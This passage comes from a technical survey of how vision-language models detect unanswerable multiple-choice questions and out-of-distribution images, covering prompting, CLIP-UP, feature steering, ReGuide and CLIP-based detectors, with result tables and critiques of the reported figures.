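| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 4.5 / 29.4 / 25.9 | 5.5 / 37.0 / 27.1 | 2.5 / 50.6 / 47.8 |

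Across all the models, accuracy on the original questions correlated only weakly with the share of altered questions rejected, with coefficients from 0.07 to 0.39. For example, LLaVA-OneVision-7B solved more than 80% of the originals with MMBench's usual prompt, but its dual accuracy without a hint stayed below 6%.

No prompt was best for every model. When the answer was missing, InternVL2-8B did much better with an added option than with an instruction, while the larger InternVL2-40B did better with the instruction. The added option cut LLaVA-NeXT-34B's dual accuracy from 50.5% to 29.9%, and GPT-4V handled replaced images best without a hint. With the instruction, InternVL2-40B beat every proprietary model on all three alterations, although without a hint it trailed them on most comparisons.

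The second prompt adds a rejection option and also requires the model to answer with a letter. Vardi and colleagues tested the letter requirement separately, without a rejection option. InternVL3-8B rejected none of the altered questions when instructed to answer directly with a letter. Removing that instruction raised its rejection rate to 44.5% and lowered its accuracy on the original questions by less than three points. Ovis2-16B's rejection rate rose from 10.0% to 46.5%. LLaVA-NeXT-34B's poor result with the added option may therefore come from the letter requirement.

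Both prompts that invite rejection also mention the specific fault, either incorrect options or an irrelevant image, depending on the test. Someone using the model wouldn't know which fault to warn it about.

GPT-4o did worst on questions with missing answers. With no hint, it rejected 52.3% of them, compared with 70.0% of questions with replaced options and 90.2% of questions with replaced images. It had rejected 84% of outliers in the smaller 200-class sample, where the prompt explained at length when to reject, so a short list of options doesn't by itself make rejection easier.

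### Why models choose a wrong option

One proposed cause is that models train almost entirely on matching images and texts. Vardi and colleagues note that valid, answerable questions dominate the training data and suggest that models learn to answer everything. They did not test this by changing the original training, but they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on examples that included unanswerable questions, which raised the share of such questions it rejected from 0.1% to 76.7%. Suitable training can therefore correct the habit, but this does not show that a lack of such examples caused it.

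Results from Miyai and colleagues suggest that visual training data doesn't fully explain why models accept a wrong option when the right one is missing. LLaVA-NeXT-13B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B were trained on the same visual questions, but their dual accuracy on questions with missing answers was 17.8% and 50.5%, respectively. The main difference between them was the underlying language model. The 34B version's may generalize better or may have learned to refuse during its earlier training.

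A second explanation is instruction tuning, the stage at which a model learns to carry out requests. If choosing an option always earns a reward and refusing never does, the model learns to choose. This fits the finding that one sentence asking for a letter eliminated InternVL3-8B's rejections. *When No Answer Is Correct* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also cites Góral and colleagues, who found that instruction tuning made text-only models less likely to detect an invalid set of options. Miyai and colleagues point out that the proprietary models, whose developers trained them to refuse some requests, did better without a hint than most open ones. But the proprietary and open models also differ in size, data and much else.

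Weak perception could produce the same errors. A model that can't count the cows reliably may not be able to rule out "four". To separate vision from language, Miyai and colleagues stated the correct answer in the prompt and asked the model to choose the matching option, with "none of the above" among the choices. GPT-4o rejected the wrong options for most types of question, and InternVL2 did fairly well, which suggests that their remaining errors came largely from reading the image. LLaVA-NeXT-13B, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL often failed even when given the answer, so better vision alone wouldn't have fixed those failures.

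If that diagnosis is right, step-by-step reasoning should help the second group more. Reasoning raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's dual accuracy on missing answers from 4.5% to 37.9%, although its accuracy on the originals fell from 85.4% to 77.1%. InternVL2-8B barely changed, from 28.5% to 29.0%, and GPT-4o gained two points. On replaced images, reasoning made both InternVL2-8B and GPT-4o worse, with GPT-4o falling from 65.2% to 57.2%.

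Poor perception does not fully explain the errors, even for GPT-4o, which had correctly answered many questions that it failed to reject once the correct option was removed. However, answering the original questions requires less certainty. A model can pick "three" because it seems likelier than two, four or eight, without being sure enough of the count to reject the other options when "three" is missing.

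Two experiments would help to distinguish the causes. The first would train copies of one model on different shares of mismatched questions and test each copy before and after instruction tuning. If rejection falls only after instruction tuning, the reward for choosing is the more likely cause. If rejection is poor from the start and improves with the share of mismatches, the training data are the more likely cause. The second experiment would also ask each question without options, and count false acceptances only where the model had answered correctly in its own words. A failure to identify the right answer couldn't explain those errors.

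### Missing answers in video

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues repeated the missing-answer test with questions about videos. They tried adding a "none of the above" option, telling the model it could answer "none", and using the standard prompt, which asks for one of the options. The table shows results for EgoSchema, a set of questions about long first-person videos. The last three columns show the share of altered questions each model rejected.

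| Model | Accuracy on originals | Added option | Instruction | Standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 60.6% | 52.6% | 1.4% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 68.0% | 40.6% | 17.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 31.0% | 28.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.6% | 21.0% | 23.2% | 1.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.2% | 9.6% | 2.2% | 0.0% |

No model rejected more than 2.4% of altered questions with the standard prompt, either on this set or on Video-MME, a broader collection. GPT-4o rejected 1.0%, compared with 52.3% on still images without a hint. The prompt probably explains part of that gap, because the video prompt told models to select an option and the image prompt didn't.

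InternVL3-8B had the highest accuracy on the originals in the table and the lowest rejection rates. However, a given model chose "none of the above" more often on questions whose originals it had answered correctly, although the rates stayed low even then.

Rejection was harder when the wrong options resembled the missing answer. The average text similarity between the two was 0.78 on Video-MME's questions about time and sequence, against 0.66 on the other questions. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the rejection option for 17.4% of altered questions overall but only 2.3% of those that required reasoning about time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, did better on temporal reasoning than overall.

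Showing more frames raised accuracy on the originals but lowered rejection. For Gemma3-12B, going from 8 frames to 16 lowered the rejection rate under the instruction from 24.5% to 18.4%. Adding eight copies of the last frame to the 8 made the input equally long but lowered the rate only to 23.3%, so the extra visual content seems to matter more than the length. Wang and colleagues suggest that it gives the model more material to match against a wrong option. This result counts against the view that weak perception causes false acceptance, since models accepted more wrong options when they saw more of the video.

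Step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's rejection rate on Video-MME from 17.4% to 48.2% with the added option, but only from 0.7% to 4.4% with the standard prompt. Accuracy on the originals fell by three points, and the average reply with the added option grew from 8 tokens to 1,057.

These rates are not dual accuracies, because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the original questions without a rejection option. A model that answered "none" too readily would therefore score higher on the altered questions without losing accuracy on the originals. Qwen2.5-Omni's results are hard to interpret for the same reason. It rejected 61.7% of altered Video-MME questions under the instruction but only 19.9% with the added option.

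### Adding a similarity signal

CLIP-UP, the method of Vardi and colleagues, supplies a generative model with evidence from a contrastive one. For each option, a program joins the question and the option into one text $s_i$ and encodes it with Structure-CLIP, a version of CLIP that is better at telling similar sentences apart. It then multiplies the text vector by the image vector, component by component:

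$$\mathbf{u}_i=\mathbf{v}_{\text{image}}\odot\mathbf{v}_{s_i}$$

The components of $\mathbf{u}_i$ sum to the usual similarity score, so the vector holds more detail than the score alone. A small layer turns the vectors for all the options into one extra input for the language model. Only this layer is trained, on 699 pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions. A stronger version also trains LoRA weights, a small set of additions to the model's own weights, and feeds the same vectors into them.

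The table compares the stronger version with the best of the three prompts and with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. The figures are averages over the three alterations.

| Model | Dual accuracy, best prompt | Dual accuracy, LoRA | Dual accuracy, CLIP-UP | Accuracy on originals, unmodified model | Accuracy on originals, CLIP-UP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 38.1% | 50.3% | 53.1% | 67.7% | 60.7% |
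| Phi-3.5-Vision | 39.0% | 53.7% | 62.3% | 78.6% | 70.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 70.4% | 71.6% | 79.2% | 89.0% | 85.8% |
| Ovis2-16B | 71.7% | 76.7% | 80.6% | 88.4% | 87.5% |

CLIP-UP had the highest dual accuracy for all four models, but accuracy on answerable questions dropped, by amounts ranging from under one point for Ovis2 to more than eight for Phi-3.5. Vardi and colleagues argue that some of the lost answers did not reflect real knowledge, because the unmodified model may have reached them by ruling out worse options. That is plausible, but users still get fewer correct answers to answerable questions.

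A control experiment in the CLIP-UP paper replaced the similarity vectors with a single learned vector that was the same for every question and so carried no information about the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B's dual accuracy still rose from 0.1% to 45.3%, compared with 51.2% for the simpler version of CLIP-UP. About 88% of the gain therefore came without new visual evidence. The model apparently had much of the information it needed but lacked the tendency to act on it. This favors training over perception as the explanation for false acceptance, at least in this model.

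The similarity signal also performed poorly on its own. A classifier built on the same vectors rejected 84.7% of the altered questions, but its accuracy on the originals fell to 35.2%. The signal worked much better as one of several inputs to a model that could also process the question.

### Steering the model's internal features

In *Dr. No* (November 2026), Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues introduced a method of the same name that needs neither a second model nor retraining. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a small number of active features. The researchers gave LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B answerable and unanswerable questions, then compared the features when it correctly rejected a question with those when it correctly answered one. They kept the three features most associated with each outcome.

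While the model reads a new prompt, the program adds the rejection features to its internal state and subtracts the answering ones:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}=\mathbf{h}+g(x)\,\alpha\,(\mathbf{v}_{\text{reject}}-\mathbf{v}_{\text{answer}})$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the internal state at one layer, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $g(x)$, which lies between 0 and 1, grows with how active the rejection features already are. The program therefore has little effect on ordinary questions.

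Each cell below gives percentages for removed answers, replaced options and replaced images, in that order.

| Method | Accuracy on originals | Altered questions rejected | Dual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 81.1 / 78.8 / 76.3 | 32.3 / 65.3 / 78.1 | 24.6 / 37.2 / 53.4 |
| Instruction to reject | 75.7 / 73.8 / 63.0 | 56.1 / 87.2 / 97.1 | 37.7 / 50.5 / 52.3 |
| Threshold on answer probability | 61.6 / 72.2 / 78.3 | 78.7 / 84.2 / 76.3 | 41.3 / 48.4 / 54.7 |
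| Steering | 80.4 / 77.9 / 75.1 | 40.9 / 77.4 / 84.6 | 30.2 / 45.5 / 57.6 |
| Steering and instruction | 75.1 / 73.1 / 62.5 | 60.2 / 92.1 / 97.6 | 39.5 / 55.5 / 52.5 |

Some of these dual accuracies are lower than should be possible given the other two figures. For the unmodified model with replaced options, dual accuracy should be at least 78.8 + 65.3 − 100 = 44.1%, but the reported value is 37.2%. This is probably because Hasanov and colleagues required the model to succeed in every ordering of the options for dual accuracy but not for the other two measures. The methods can still be compared within each measure.

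Steering lowered accuracy on the original questions by at most 1.2 points, much less than the instruction did. Hasanov and colleagues write that steering improved on the instruction for all three alterations, but their results show this only for replaced images. On UNK-VQA, another set of answerable and unanswerable visual questions, steering raised correct rejections from 33.2% to 50.3% but lowered accuracy on answerable questions more than before, from 37.5% to 31.5%. With the instruction, the model answered only 6.1% of the answerable questions correctly.

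LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B rejected nearly all the listed images in the 200-class task. Here, without steering, it accepted a wrong option for two thirds of the questions whose right answer was missing. How readily it rejects evidently depends on the task and the prompt.

The threshold method is the only one in the table that works like the outlier detectors described earlier. The model answers as usual, and a program discards the answer if its average token probability falls below a limit set on separate data. This gave the highest dual accuracy on missing answers, 41.3% against 30.2% for steering, but it discarded many correct answers and lowered accuracy on the original questions by almost 20 points. A different limit would change this balance, so the two dual accuracies reflect particular settings and don't show which signal better separates questions that have a correct option from those that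 don't.

Hasanov and colleagues compared the signals without setting a threshold, using the rejection features themselves as a score. AUROC was highest for replaced options and images and lowest for missing answers. They suggest that the features respond to a mismatch between the image, the question and the options. When only the right answer is missing, the image and the question still fit together, so the model has to work out the answer and check it against the options to detect the problem.

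## Letting the model first name what else the image might be

When a list doesn't include the right name for an image, a model has to work out what the image shows before it can reject the names on the list. Kim and colleagues made this a separate step in the second half of their study. Each model first named other things the image might show, a program added those names to the list, and the model then classified the image again. They call the method Reflexive Guidance, or ReGuide.

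### Two passes over one image

In the first pass, the model proposes 40 class names. Twenty should name things that look similar to the image, and 20 should name things that look different or belong to another domain. The model must not propose any of the 200 listed classes and should avoid names that closely resemble one another. Models sometimes break these rules, so a program deletes names spelled exactly like a listed class, removes duplicates and cuts longer sets down to 40. If the model proposes too few names, the program uses the ones it has.

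The second pass adds the new names to the earlier prompt, so the model rates up to 241 options: 200 listed classes, 40 proposed names and "none of these classes". The score is still the largest share that any listed class receives, but the proposed names now receive shares too. Choosing a proposed name counts as rejecting the image.

One of the outliers was a donut. Without ReGuide, the model called it a bagel, which is a listed class. With ReGuide, it chose "chocolate dipped donut", one of its own suggestions. The invented ratings below illustrate the effect on the score at a temperature of 10, with every option not shown rated 0.

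| Case | Bagel | None of these classes | Chocolate dipped donut | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 90 | 5 | not offered | 0.98 |
| ReGuide, bagel rating falls | 20 | 0 | 95 | 0.0005 |
| ReGuide, bagel rating unchanged | 90 | 0 | 95 | 0.37 |

The last row shows that the score drops even if the model rates "bagel" as highly as before, because the better name accounts for most of the total.

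The proposed names don't have to include the right one. In an example from the conference slides by Kim and colleagues, the listed classes are airplane, bird and cat, and the image shows a whippet. The model proposed names including greyhound, saluki and basenji, but not whippet. It then gave 48.5 to "none of these classes" and 31.8 to greyhound. Cat, the highest-rated listed class, got only 0.4. The rejection option stays on the list for cases like this, when no suggestion fits well.

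### Large gains on near outliers

Kim and colleagues tested ReGuide on the smaller sample of 4,170 queries, which contains 400 listed images. They used GPT-4o and two InternVL2 models, and left out LLaVA-v1.6 and GLM-4v because the method depends on good image recognition. Each cell gives AUROC without ReGuide, then with it.

| Outliers | InternVL2-26B | InternVL2-76B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
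| NINCO (near) | 58.31 → 86.53 | 71.89 → 91.35 | 93.96 → 96.76 |
| SSB-Hard (near) | 52.51 → 90.41 | 62.02 → 87.65 | 82.28 → 92.56 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 80.66 → 98.02 | 96.43 → 95.35 | 98.11 → 97.08 |
| Textures (far) | 85.25 → 97.05 | 92.15 → 93.38 | 95.37 → 95.96 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 75.72 → 97.68 | 90.40 → 93.95 | 97.82 → 96.82 |
| All outliers | 63.11 → 93.19 | 75.30 → 90.60 | 89.85 → 94.61 |

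The near collections improved most. On SSB-Hard, InternVL2-26B rose from close to chance to an AUROC of 90.41, above the larger InternVL2 model. Far outliers left less room for improvement, and AUROC on iNaturalist fell by about a point for both InternVL2-76B and GPT-4o.

The gains came from the models assigning more outliers to a non-listed option. The share rose from 26.88% to 89.13% for InternVL2-26B, from 55.54% to 91.07% for InternVL2-76B and from 83.92% to 95.97% for GPT-4o. The 89.13% figure comes from a faulty count. InternVL2-26B gave 3,592 valid responses, and subtracting the 2,974 reported for outliers would leave 618 listed images, but the sample has only 400. The model's accuracy and false acceptance rates fit about 340 listed images and 3,250 outliers, which would put the share at nearly 90%.

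InternVL2-26B had the same image encoder, the same weights and a rejection option in both tests. It could often name the object, or something close to it, but still chose a listed class until its own suggestion appeared among the options. So for many of these images, poor recognition doesn't explain why the model accepted a wrong option.

Naming the right class doesn't always help, however. For the SSB-Hard photograph labeled "boar", GPT-4o proposed "boar" and "wild boar" in the first pass, then rated "pig" 95 in the second. That answer may be defensible, since a boar can be a male domestic pig. GPT-4o also called another outlier, labeled "peacock", a monarch butterfly. The label presumably refers to the peacock butterfly, because the names GPT-4o proposed as similar to the image were all insects, such as moth, wasp and damselfly. The list contained no other butterfly to choose. If GPT-4o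 had proposed "peacock", the program would have deleted it, because the bird of that name is a listed class.

The improvement also appears when all the models are scored on the same images. On the 1,430 images with valid responses in all six tests, AUROC rose from 64.55 to 93.22 for InternVL2-26B, from 74.82 to 90.58 for InternVL2-76B and from 88.62 to 93.90 for GPT-4o.

The evidence that this improves classification of listed images is weaker. When Kim and colleagues scored each model on its own valid responses, accuracy rose by one to two points. They suggest that similar names encourage the model to compare fine details, and cite a toy poodle for which the suggestions included cockapoo and cavapoo. But on the shared images, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.85% to 92.18%. Those percentages fit 168 and 165 correct answers out of 179, a difference of three images, and the gains for the InternVL2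 models are nearly as small.

### Names from the image or from the list

Adding 40 options might help regardless of what the names are. To test this, Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o to propose 40 names based only on the text of the 200 listed classes, with no image. They then gave InternVL2-26B the same 40 names for every photograph.

| InternVL2-26B | Valid responses | AUROC, all outliers | AUROC, SSB-Hard | FPR95, all outliers |
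|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added names | 61.0% | 63.11 | 52.51 | 73.12% |
| Names from text | 69.9% | 65.88 | 53.55 | 62.64% |
| Names from the image | 86.1% | 93.19 | 90.41 | 10.27% |

Names from text raised AUROC by less than three points, compared with 30 points for names from the image. The 40 fixed names included lynx, walrus, motorcycle and typewriter. They also happened to include caracal, which would help with the caracals in NINCO, but they can't cover the 980 outlier classes of SSB-Hard. ReGuide offers a new set for each image, so it draws on far more names across the test.

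The comparison therefore shows the value of choosing names for each image, but not how a much longer fixed list would perform. Kim and colleagues describe the added names as the only change to the second-pass prompt, but the version printed in the paper also has one sample answer instead of the original two. This difference could have affected the results, but the test with names from text used the same new prompt and produced only a small gain, which suggests that the missing sample matters little.

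The similar names probably contribute most to detection. GPT-4o proposed nearly the same "dissimilar" names for a dog, a bird and a scaly surface, including umbrella, wristwatch, bicycle and electric fan. A model is unlikely to choose "electric fan" for a bird. InternVL2-26B often failed to separate similar from dissimilar names, and its "dissimilar" names for a softball photograph included catcher, baseball glove and batter. Testing each group of 20 names separately would show whether the dissimilar ones help enough to justify including them.

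### Why FPR95 got worse for the stronger models

AUROC improved for all three models, but FPR95 rose for InternVL2-76B and GPT-4o. For both, the false acceptance rate fell at the threshold that keeps 90% of listed images, rather than the 95% used in FPR95.

| Model | Outliers given a listed class | False acceptance, keeping 90% of listed images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-26B | 73.1% → about 10% | 73.12% → 10.24% | 73.12% → 10.27% |
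| InternVL2-76B | 44.5% → 8.9% | 44.46% → 8.92% | 44.46% → 64.36% |
| GPT-4o | 16.1% → 4.0% | 15.62% → 4.02% | 19.34% → 25.66% |

The cause is the same limit that gave InternVL2-76B an FPR95 of 100% in the main test. Before ReGuide, the model accepted 95.1% of listed images, just above the required 95%. The formula for two-valued scores gives 90.1% after ReGuide, which is slightly too low because the model classified 90.9% of listed images correctly and must have accepted all of those. Adding ECE to accuracy gives about 92.5%. By either estimate, the model now accepts fewer than 95%, so the threshold has to drop into the range of scores it gives to rejected images.

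Lowering the threshold that far lets in many more outliers. With ReGuide, InternVL2-76B gave valid responses to 375 listed images and has to accept 357 of them to reach 95%. Going by its own verdicts, it accepts between 341 and about 347. Accepting the 10 to 16 more it needs raises the number of accepted outliers from 323 to about 2,330. For GPT-4o, accepting about six more listed images raises the number of accepted outliers from 121 to roughly 770.

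Small differences in rating determine the order of the rejected images, as they may have done for LLaVA-v1.6. The FPR95 of 64.36% therefore partly depends on whether the model happened to write 100 or 95 for a name it had proposed.

The change is different for a user who follows the model's verdicts. InternVL2-76B's false acceptance rate fell from 44% to 9%, while the share of listed images it wrongly rejected rose from about 5% to between 7% and 9%. This is worthwhile in most uses, but not if listed images greatly outnumber outliers or if wrongly rejecting a listed image would do serious harm.

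### Are the labels to blame?

Kim and colleagues attribute the higher FPR95 to a small number of listed images with ambiguous or inaccurate labels. In their view, stronger models suggest a name that fits the picture better than its label, then choose that name with high confidence. They conclude that the increase is "not a negative effect of ReGuide".

Bad labels could be common enough to cover the increase in rejections. InternVL2-76B rejected 19 listed images before ReGuide and about 28 to 34 after it. Kisel and colleagues found no correct label for 4.3% of the ImageNet images they re-examined. At that rate, about 16 of these 375 images would have no correct label, which is more than the increase. But the labels were the same in both tests, so bad labels can't be the whole cause. Something about the added names made the models reject more of the images.

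The examples that Kim and colleagues print only partly support their reading. One image labeled "chimpanzee" apparently shows a toy, and GPT-4o answered "monkey figurine" with a confidence of 95. Whether a toy chimpanzee belongs under "chimpanzee" is debatable. Another image, labeled "bee", mainly shows a plant that looks like a cactus. If a bee is also visible, the image contains a listed object, and rejecting it is an error unless the user only cares about the main object.

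Other errors seem to come from the suggestions themselves. GPT-4o called an image labeled "grand piano" a "grand piano mechanism", which is part of a grand piano. For a photograph labeled "wheelbarrow", it gave scores of 90 to both "wheelbarrow" and "wheel", so the listed class got only half the total although the model had recognized it. The suggestions for that image also included "garden barrow", another name for a wheelbarrow. The cleaning step removes only exact matches, so parts and synonyms of a listed object can remain as competing answers.

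Detectors that use CLIP have the same problem. *NegRefine* (2025) reports that methods which compare an image with a set of unrelated words reject listed images when one of those words is a subcategory of a listed class. The fixed names that GPT-4o proposed from text include "cheetah cub", a subcategory of the listed class "cheetah". *NegRefine* also finds that these methods struggle with images that match several names, some listed and some not, as the bee and the wheelbarrow do here.

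A stricter cleaning step could remove names that are too close in meaning to a listed class. It would have to remove "garden barrow" but keep "donut", even though "donut" resembles "bagel".

The printed examples come from the extremes of the score range, so they don't show how common each kind of error is. Bad labels explain some of the rejections, but an unknown number are errors that the method introduced. In a better test, annotators who couldn't see the models' answers would decide whether each listed image that a model rejected (roughly 30 for InternVL2-76B and 20 for GPT-4o) shows its labeled class. Kim and colleagues released the images and responses, so anyone could run this test.

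### More calls and fewer usable answers

ReGuide raised the rate of valid responses from 61.0% to 86.1% for InternVL2-26B, but lowered it slightly for InternVL2-76B and from 87.6% to 79.6% for GPT-4o. The table below counts all 400 listed images, including those with no valid response. Its figures are calculated from the published percentages, and those marked "about" are the closest fit.

| Model | Listed images with a valid response | Listed images classified correctly |
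|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-26B | 308 → about 340 | 281 → about 318 |
| InternVL2-76B | 385 → 375 | 343 → 341 |
| GPT-4o | 374 → about 310 | 339 → about 285 |

With ReGuide, GPT-4o's reported accuracy rose from 90.64% to 91.59%, but it correctly classified about 54 fewer images because it gave far fewer valid responses. Before ReGuide, it gave invalid responses twice as often for outliers as for listed images. Afterwards, it did so for more than a fifth of the images in each group, so an invalid response was no longer a sign that the image was an outlier. If a user treated every invalid response as a rejection, GPT-4o with ReGuide would reject about 28% of listed images.

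The second call also requires more computation and money. Kim and colleagues estimate that ReGuide needs 14% more computation for the InternVL2 models, assuming the system processes the image once and reuses the result. They sent GPT-4o each step as a separate request, which raised the bill for the sample by 47%, from $73 to $107. Since fewer answers were valid, the cost per valid answer rose more, by about 60%, from 2.0 to 3.2 cents. They suggest combining both steps in one prompt to save money.

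The model's recognition errors also affect the method. If the object takes up little of the image, the model may propose names for the background or names too broad to help. This risk is greater for weaker models such as LLaVA-v1.6.

### Using the names but not the ratings

Two later methods also have a generative model propose text, but use CLIP to compute the score. Every image then gets a continuous score, and the generative model's refusals, formatting errors and round numbers no longer directly affect that score.

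Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ANTS*, build on NegLabel, an earlier detector that compares an image with the listed names and with thousands of words far from them in meaning. With $s_i$ as the cosine between the image and text $i$, $Y$ as the listed names and $N$ as the other texts, the score is the share of the total that goes to the list:

$$S(x)=\frac{\sum_{i\in Y}e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i\in Y}e^{s_i/\tau}+\sum_{j\in N}e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

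ANTS replaces NegLabel's fixed words with text based on images the system has already processed. LLaVA-1.5-7B writes short descriptions of earlier images that were probably outliers, which helps with far outliers. For near outliers, ANTS finds the listed classes that CLIP predicts most often and has LLaVA name similar things. In one example, LLaVA suggests donut, pastry, muffin, bread and croissant. The final score is a weighted average of the scores from the two kinds of text, with weights that adjust to the outliers encountered so far.

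With all 1,000 ImageNet classes listed, ANTS raised NegLabel's AUROC from 76.92 to 82.15 on near outliers and from 93.30 to 96.50 on far ones. But when LLaVA proposed similar names for every listed class, FPR95 on near outliers was 74.4%, worse than NegLabel's 68.2%, because many of the extra names resembled nothing in the outlier images and only added noise. Limiting the suggestions to the 8% of classes predicted most often lowered FPR95 to 63.1%.

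ANTS is also fast, averaging 2.84 milliseconds per image, because most images never reach the generative model. But it needs a stream of test images that includes outliers, and an image's score can depend on the images before it, whereas ReGuide treats each image separately.

*Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MM-OOD, a method that chooses the extra class names before testing. For near outliers, it picks one typical photograph of each listed class and has LLaVA propose classes that look similar. CLIP then computes a softmax over the listed and proposed names, and the score is the largest share for a listed name minus a quarter of the largest share for a proposed name. In tests with 10 and 20 ImageNet classes, average FPR95 was 4.51%, compared with 6.69% for a method that proposes names from text alone.

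Photographs of listed classes worked poorly for far outliers because LLaVA's suggestions stayed too close to those classes. Xu and colleagues therefore had an image generator draw something unlike the listed classes and showed LLaVA the result. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes listed, this lowered average FPR95 only from 58.27% to 57.34% in the best setting, compared with names from text. ReGuide gained much more from using images instead of text to propose names, perhaps because its suggestions come from the same image the model has to judge.

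## GPT-4o against detectors built on image-text similarity

A user may not need a generative model if CLIP can do the scoring. In *Beyond Retraining*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on three datasets. They gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini an image and a list of class names, and asked for the main object's class or the word "unknown". They compared these models with VLM-OpenXpert, their own detector built on CLIP.

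### A metric for one decision per image

A one-word answer gives no score for ranking images, so AUROC doesn't apply. Li and colleagues used HOS, the harmonic mean of two percentages. Let $K$ be the accuracy on listed images, averaged over the classes, and $U$ the share of outliers that the model rejects:

$$\text{HOS}=\frac{2KU}{K+U}$$

The four invented models below show how it differs from an ordinary average.

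| Behavior | Listed images classified correctly | Outliers rejected | Ordinary average | HOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 70% | 70% | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Accepts too readily | 95% | 45% | 70.0 | 61.1 |
| Accepts everything | 95% | 0% | 47.5 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 50.0 | 0 |

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two rates, so a model that accepts most outliers scores poorly even if it classifies listed images well. Like dual accuracy, HOS penalizes ordinary classification errors, because a listed image counts only if the model names the right class.

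HOS doesn't show which kind of error a model makes more often. A score of 55.0 could mean that a model classified 95% of listed images correctly and rejected 39% of outliers, or the reverse. Both rates must be at least 38% for that score, since neither can exceed 100%.

### Close on household objects, far behind elsewhere

| Model | Office-Home, photographs (25 listed classes) | DomainNet, clip art (100 listed classes) | Flowers102 (65 listed classes) |
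|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.2 | 55.0 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.8 | 55.0 | 52.7 |
| VLM-OpenXpert, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 89.5 | 83.2 | 70.2 |
| VLM-OpenXpert, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 85.4 | 75.6 | 68.8 |

GPT-4o matched the larger CLIP model on photographs of everyday objects but trailed it by 28 points on clip art and 17 on flowers. Li and colleagues write that GPT-4o's performance fell as the datasets and the number of categories grew. They attribute this to GPT-4o being a general-purpose model that wasn't designed for classification.

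List length doesn't explain the results well. GPT-4o's lowest score came with 65 names, not 100. It did much better on the 200-class task, where its accuracy and rejection rate in Kim and colleagues' smaller sample correspond to an HOS of about 87, or 78 if every invalid response counts as an error. That test had a more detailed prompt and included some easy outliers, but it shows that a long list alone doesn't necessarily reduce GPT-4o's HOS to 55.

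The three datasets also differ in what the images show. Flowers102 requires the model to tell flower species apart, and clip art consists of drawings. VLM-OpenXpert's own scores varied with the type of image. With 100 listed DomainNet classes, its CLIP ViT-L/14 version scored 87.3 on photographs, 82.9 on clip art and 39.4 on quick sketches. The 82.9 comes from a separate table and differs slightly from the 83.2 above. Running GPT-4o on the DomainNet photographs with the same 100 names would show whether the list or the drawings caused its drop.

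The researchers matched GPT-4o's replies to the class names as text, which may also have affected its results, because a strict match would count a shortened or alternative name as wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were more than four points apart on household objects but nearly level on the other two datasets. A shared problem with the prompt or the matching could explain the near-equal scores, although the two models might instead find the images in those datasets equally hard.

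### What the CLIP method gets to see

GPT-4o judged each image separately, while VLM-OpenXpert uses the whole set of unlabeled test images before it decides on any of them. It works in four steps:

1. For every image, CLIP computes a softmax over the listed names. The score is the entropy of the resulting shares, which is zero if one class takes everything and highest if all classes are equal. Outliers should therefore score high.
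2. The program reshapes the scores with a Box–Cox transformation, so that they look more like two overlapping bell curves. It fits the two curves and places the threshold halfway between their centers.
3. It selects the images that are most clearly outliers and finds the main directions that their vectors share. It then subtracts part of every image's component along those directions.
4. It scores the images again and fits a new threshold.

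The third step addresses a weakness in CLIP that Li and colleagues measured. In Office-Home, CLIP placed nearly all the images of "keyboard", an unlisted class, under the listed class "computer". For 53% of the unlisted classes, CLIP placed more than half of the images under a single listed class. The filtering reduced the share of such classes to 24%.

The method's success depends heavily on the threshold, and access to the test images helps a great deal in setting it. On the Office-Home photographs, CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 52.8 with a threshold at half the maximum score, 80.1 with a threshold at the average score of the test images, and 82.8 with the fitted curves. Adding filtering raised this to 85.7. Half the maximum is a crude choice, and a user with a few labeled photographs could probably do better. GPT-4o scored 89.2 without any of these adjustments.

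On clip art, maximum concept matching with CLIP ViT-L/14 and a threshold at the average score reached 75.4, 20 points above GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's deficit isn't due to the more elaborate steps. But that threshold also came from the test images, so the gap doesn't show how CLIP would do on a single image with no others to compare it with.

Using unlabeled images is reasonable if a user has a large archive to sort, but not if the system has to judge the first photograph it receives. The fitted threshold also relies on outliers being common. When Li and colleagues varied the number of unlisted classes in Office-Home, they left at least 25 of the 65 classes unlisted in every setting. If only one image in a thousand were an outlier, there might be no second curve to fit.

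GPT-4o also had disadvantages. It was instructed to answer "unknown" if the main object belonged to none of the listed categories, but the prompt included no sample answers or advice for doubtful cases. It also had no threshold that a user could adjust to reduce false acceptances. The experiment therefore compares a tuned detector with one untuned prompt. It is good evidence that asking GPT-4o for a name or "unknown" can work badly, but weaker evidence about how GPT-4o would perform with a better prompt.

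### A stronger baseline for the 200-class task

The evaluation by Kim and colleagues instead favored generative models, because its contrastive baseline was OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, a small model with a plain similarity score. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) tested several detectors on the same benchmark with OpenAI's original CLIP models. NegLabel adds unrelated words to the comparison, and TAG averages the scores from several altered versions of the prompts. The table gives AUROC as a percentage for label sets of 200 and 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the same outlier collections for both.

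| CLIP model | Method | Near, 200 classes | Far, 200 classes | Near, 1,000 classes | Far, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
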